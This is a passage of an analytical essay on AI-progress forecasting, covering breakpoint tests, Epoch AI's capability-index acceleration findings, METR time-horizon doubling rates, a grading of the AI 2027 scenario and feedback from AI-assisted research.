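Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, had the best record. Writing two years after Cotra, he expected faster algorithmic progress. He also said the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for important inputs instead of ranges. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as today's median expectation. If she had drawn the rate of algorithmic progress from a range that included 3x a year, the model would have given early dates more weight, and a sensitivity analysis could have identified that rate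 as one of the most important inputs.

### Testing for a change of slope

Bio Anchors underestimated a growth rate that was already high. A forecaster can also measure a rate correctly and then see it change. To look for this, statisticians use a breakpoint test. They fit one straight line to the data, then fit two lines that meet at some date, trying many dates and keeping the best. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test needs a penalty for the additional parameters. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

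n × ln(total squared error) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of readings and k the number of parameters. The version with the lower value wins. A straight line has two parameters and a broken line has four (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break). With 20 readings, the broken line has to reduce the squared error by at least 26% to win. With ten readings, it needs 37%.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster after October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that growth on the index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

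That warning matters for the size of the acceleration. GLaM, a model from December 2021, has an index value of 109, with a range of 89 to 116. A line from there to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 rises by about 8 points a year. If GLaM's true value were at the bottom of its range, the early rate would be 16 points a year and there would be no acceleration. If it were at the top, the early rate would be 5 and progress would have tripled in speed. Epoch fits its trend to more than two models, so its estimate is less sensitive to any one model's score, but the early slope still depends on poorly measured models.

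Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) judged curves by how well they predicted new data, rather than by how well they fitted old data, as a breakpoint test does. It fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to a given date, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then added another reading and repeated the process.

Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted these measures best, one for models that reason at length and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which uses WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch suggests that developers may not have trained their models for such problems, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before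 reasoning models, so a change in trend would have been hard to detect.

Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine the exact growth rate. This leaves the long-term forecast uncertain, because some of those curves settle into steady growth and others keep speeding up. More recent data favour steady growth so far, because Epoch AI measured a straight-line rise of 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards.

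The agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* notes that the ECI and METR's time horizon could both show an acceleration because of a shared flaw in measurement. Developers train models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, so scores on many benchmarks can start rising faster at the same time without other abilities improving any faster.

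### How few models decide the answer

METR's time horizon doubled about every 207 days over 2019 to 2025, which is 3.4x a year. If the trend starts in 2024, it doubled every 89 days, or 17x a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the recent rate between these, at about 10x a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute.

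Such estimates are imprecise because only a few leading models come out each year. Suppose eight models are released three months apart, the horizon doubles every four months, and each measurement is typically wrong by a factor of two. The 95% range for the doubling time is then 86 to 206 days, which covers nearly the whole span between METR's two figures. The range is narrower if the models share the same errors, for example because they all attempted the same faulty tasks.

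A faster trend can also be hard to distinguish from a single jump. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated doubling times of 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, but noted that the 2025 data also fitted a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3, followed by growth near the old rate. The table shows what each reading implies, assuming the jump equaled one doubling.

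| Reading of the record | Time from a one-hour to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | 4.2 years |
| One extra doubling at once, then every 207 days | 3.6 years |
| Doubling every 89 days | 1.8 years |

Later measurements suggest that the change is lasting. Redwood Research expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 would have grown to about 15 hours by November 2026. Faisal cites horizons of a working week, which is well above that. Their exact length is uncertain, but a return to a doubling time of 207 days looks unlikely for now.

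### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario of April 2025 contained many predictions that people could soon check. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that specific claims are more useful to discuss but less likely to be true. If a story contains ten independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. The scenario's timeline was close to co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

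It is therefore fairer to grade the scenario on its pace than on whether every detail came true. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that pace, the events the scenario places between April 2025 and the end of 2027 would run until mid-2029.

But the 65% averages very different results. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than predicted, while the score for research uplift was only 17%. Most of that low score came from a change of mind about how large uplift had been to begin with.

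An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the forecasters predicted that uplift would rise from 1.2x to 1.5x, and later estimate that it has reached 1.25x but started at only 1.05x. Uplift has then made 17% of the predicted gain if measured from the original starting point, or 67% if measured from the revised one. Their forecast of fast progress in 2027 relies more on uplift than on revenue, so the overall score alone isn't enough to determine how far to move the later dates.

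A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores accurately may still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two forecasters can agree about the scores and still disagree by many years about human-level AI if one thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

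### Effects too small to see in the past

Kwa points out that no backtest can check an effect that barely existed in the past, such as automated research.

Suppose AI made researchers 5% more productive in 2024, and this sped up algorithmic progress, otherwise 3x a year, by 5%. Effective compute would grow by an extra 0.024 powers of ten that year. At 15 ECI points per power of ten, that is less than half a point, while the uncertainty range for a leading AI model's score spans several points. Forecasting models with and without this feedback would therefore do equally well in a backtest. If AI later tripled researchers' productivity and the same rule held, the feedback would add 14 points a year, about as much as the index now gains from all causes.

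The first direct measurements are just appearing. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, but said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. If that estimate holds up, forecasters can soon test their assumptions about feedback against data, though at first the data will cover only one company and a few months.
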